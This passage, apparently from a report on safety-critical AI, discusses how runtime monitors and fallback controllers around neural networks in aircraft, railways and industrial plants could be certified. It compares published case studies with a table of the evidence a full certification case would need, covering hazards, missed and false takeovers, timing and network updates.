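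*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) lists "diverse applications" of neural networks in industry among its case studies, based on a source from 2001, but gives the safety technique as "not specified". Some of these networks may have had interlocks around them, but the entry doesn't establish that.

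For airliners, the main obstacles are probably the uncertain route to approval and the cost of the fallback, which together remove most of the reason to start a project. In industrial plants, these architectures seem at least as likely to be in use but unreported as to be absent.

### Can experience with conventional monitors fill the gap?

Engineers have relied on certified monitors for decades, so why do neural networks need case studies of their own? Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe the "safety bag", an independent monitor that, under IEC 61508, takes over the safety role from the component it checks.

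Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues' leading example is a railway interlocking system, which prevents signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. It meets SIL 4, the highest integrity level in IEC 61508. However, it did not use a neural network, and it works in a closed environment where engineers know the safety rules in advance. Engineers can list every pair of conflicting routes on a track plan, which they can't do for the situations a car may meet on a public road. The researchers therefore doubt that the technique carries over easily to open environments, though they think monitors that enforce explicit operating rules could still be useful there.

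The methods for building and verifying such monitors transfer, and experience with statistical evidence may too. Luettig and colleagues point to the European rules for landing in poor visibility, where performance depends on wind and ground equipment. An applicant can record the deviations in 30 approaches, or complete at least 46 successful ones. If 46 approaches succeed without a failure, the applicant can be 90% confident that the success rate is at least about 95%. Regulators have thus already accepted test statistics for uncertain performance, though a 95% success rate is far below what a catastrophic failure condition requires.

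Lessons about false alarms also carry over. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can create new hazards, for example when an error spreads through a system with several safety functions, or when operators get more alerts than they can handle.

A monitor's past success rate is of limited use because Terrosi and colleagues found that it can fall when developers train the same network further. Decades of service with conventional autopilots are even less useful for predicting how often a particular network will need correcting.

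### What a persuasive case study would report

An authority considering a new application would need much more than a count of successful runs. The table lists what a full case study should contain and compares it with the study by Tsai and Hariri, which was not intended as a certification case.

| Subject | What a full case study should report | What Tsai and Hariri report |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every hazard, its severity and the limit that protects against it | Three types of command fault, with severity grades and expected hazards |
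| Coverage | Conditions in which both monitor and fallback have supporting evidence, and any time spent outside them | Three layouts and varied traffic, but no proof for the fallback |
| Demand rate | Dangerous network commands per hour of normal operation | No natural rate, because they injected the faults |
| Missed takeovers | The number, with the cause of each | 59% of mission faults detected; 30 failed runs analysed |
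| False takeovers | The rate per hour and any harm or lost work | 8% of acceptable commands rejected when predicting four steps ahead |
| Timing | The longest delay from sensor reading to completed recovery, on the machine's own computer | 0.08 ms of calculation per step in a Python simulation |
| Authority's decision | The evidence the authority accepted or rejected, and any restrictions | None |
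| Network update | Which evidence the developer repeated, and how much time it took | No update; a small pilot with a different source of commands |

The demand rate is difficult to measure once the monitor is active, because after each takeover developers can't observe what the network would have done next. They can record the rejected commands and replay them in a simulator, or first have the monitor record its decisions without intervening, as the Have Raider project did. They should report demands and misses separately, because a year without accidents may mean that the monitor worked every time or that the network never needed it.

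Researchers could also report the three measures that Ferreira and colleagues describe from earlier work: safety gain (the harm the monitor prevents), residual hazard (the harm that remains) and availability loss (the useful operation lost because of the monitor). If we count failed missions as harm, Tsai and Hariri's monitor had a safety gain of 29 percentage points, but 27% of missions still failed.

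Publishing the underlying evidence would let others check it. Luettig and colleagues did this for ADIMA, a system that uses neural networks to identify lights connected to an aircraft's computers, by putting the requirements, code, data and assurance arguments online. Their case covers emergency lighting (level A) and cabin lighting (level D). However, ADIMA does not fly the aircraft, and the researchers applied the draft guidance themselves, without a ruling from an authority.

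The authority's decision would be worth publishing even if it were a refusal. The next applicant would know to improve the fallback's aerodynamic model if that were the reason, whereas a refusal based on the network's training data would suggest that the authority did not accept the architecture as a substitute for evidence about the network.

The first update after approval would test the architecture's main economic claim, that it makes updates easier. Luettig and colleagues say that changing certified software triggers recertification, which can be slow and expensive. Suppose the original approval took two years. If the authority then approved a retrained network in two weeks, after checking only its command format and processor use, the safety layer would have made updates much easier. If the authority asked for the training evidence again and took another 18 months, most of the promised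 benefit would be lost, even if the monitor worked perfectly.
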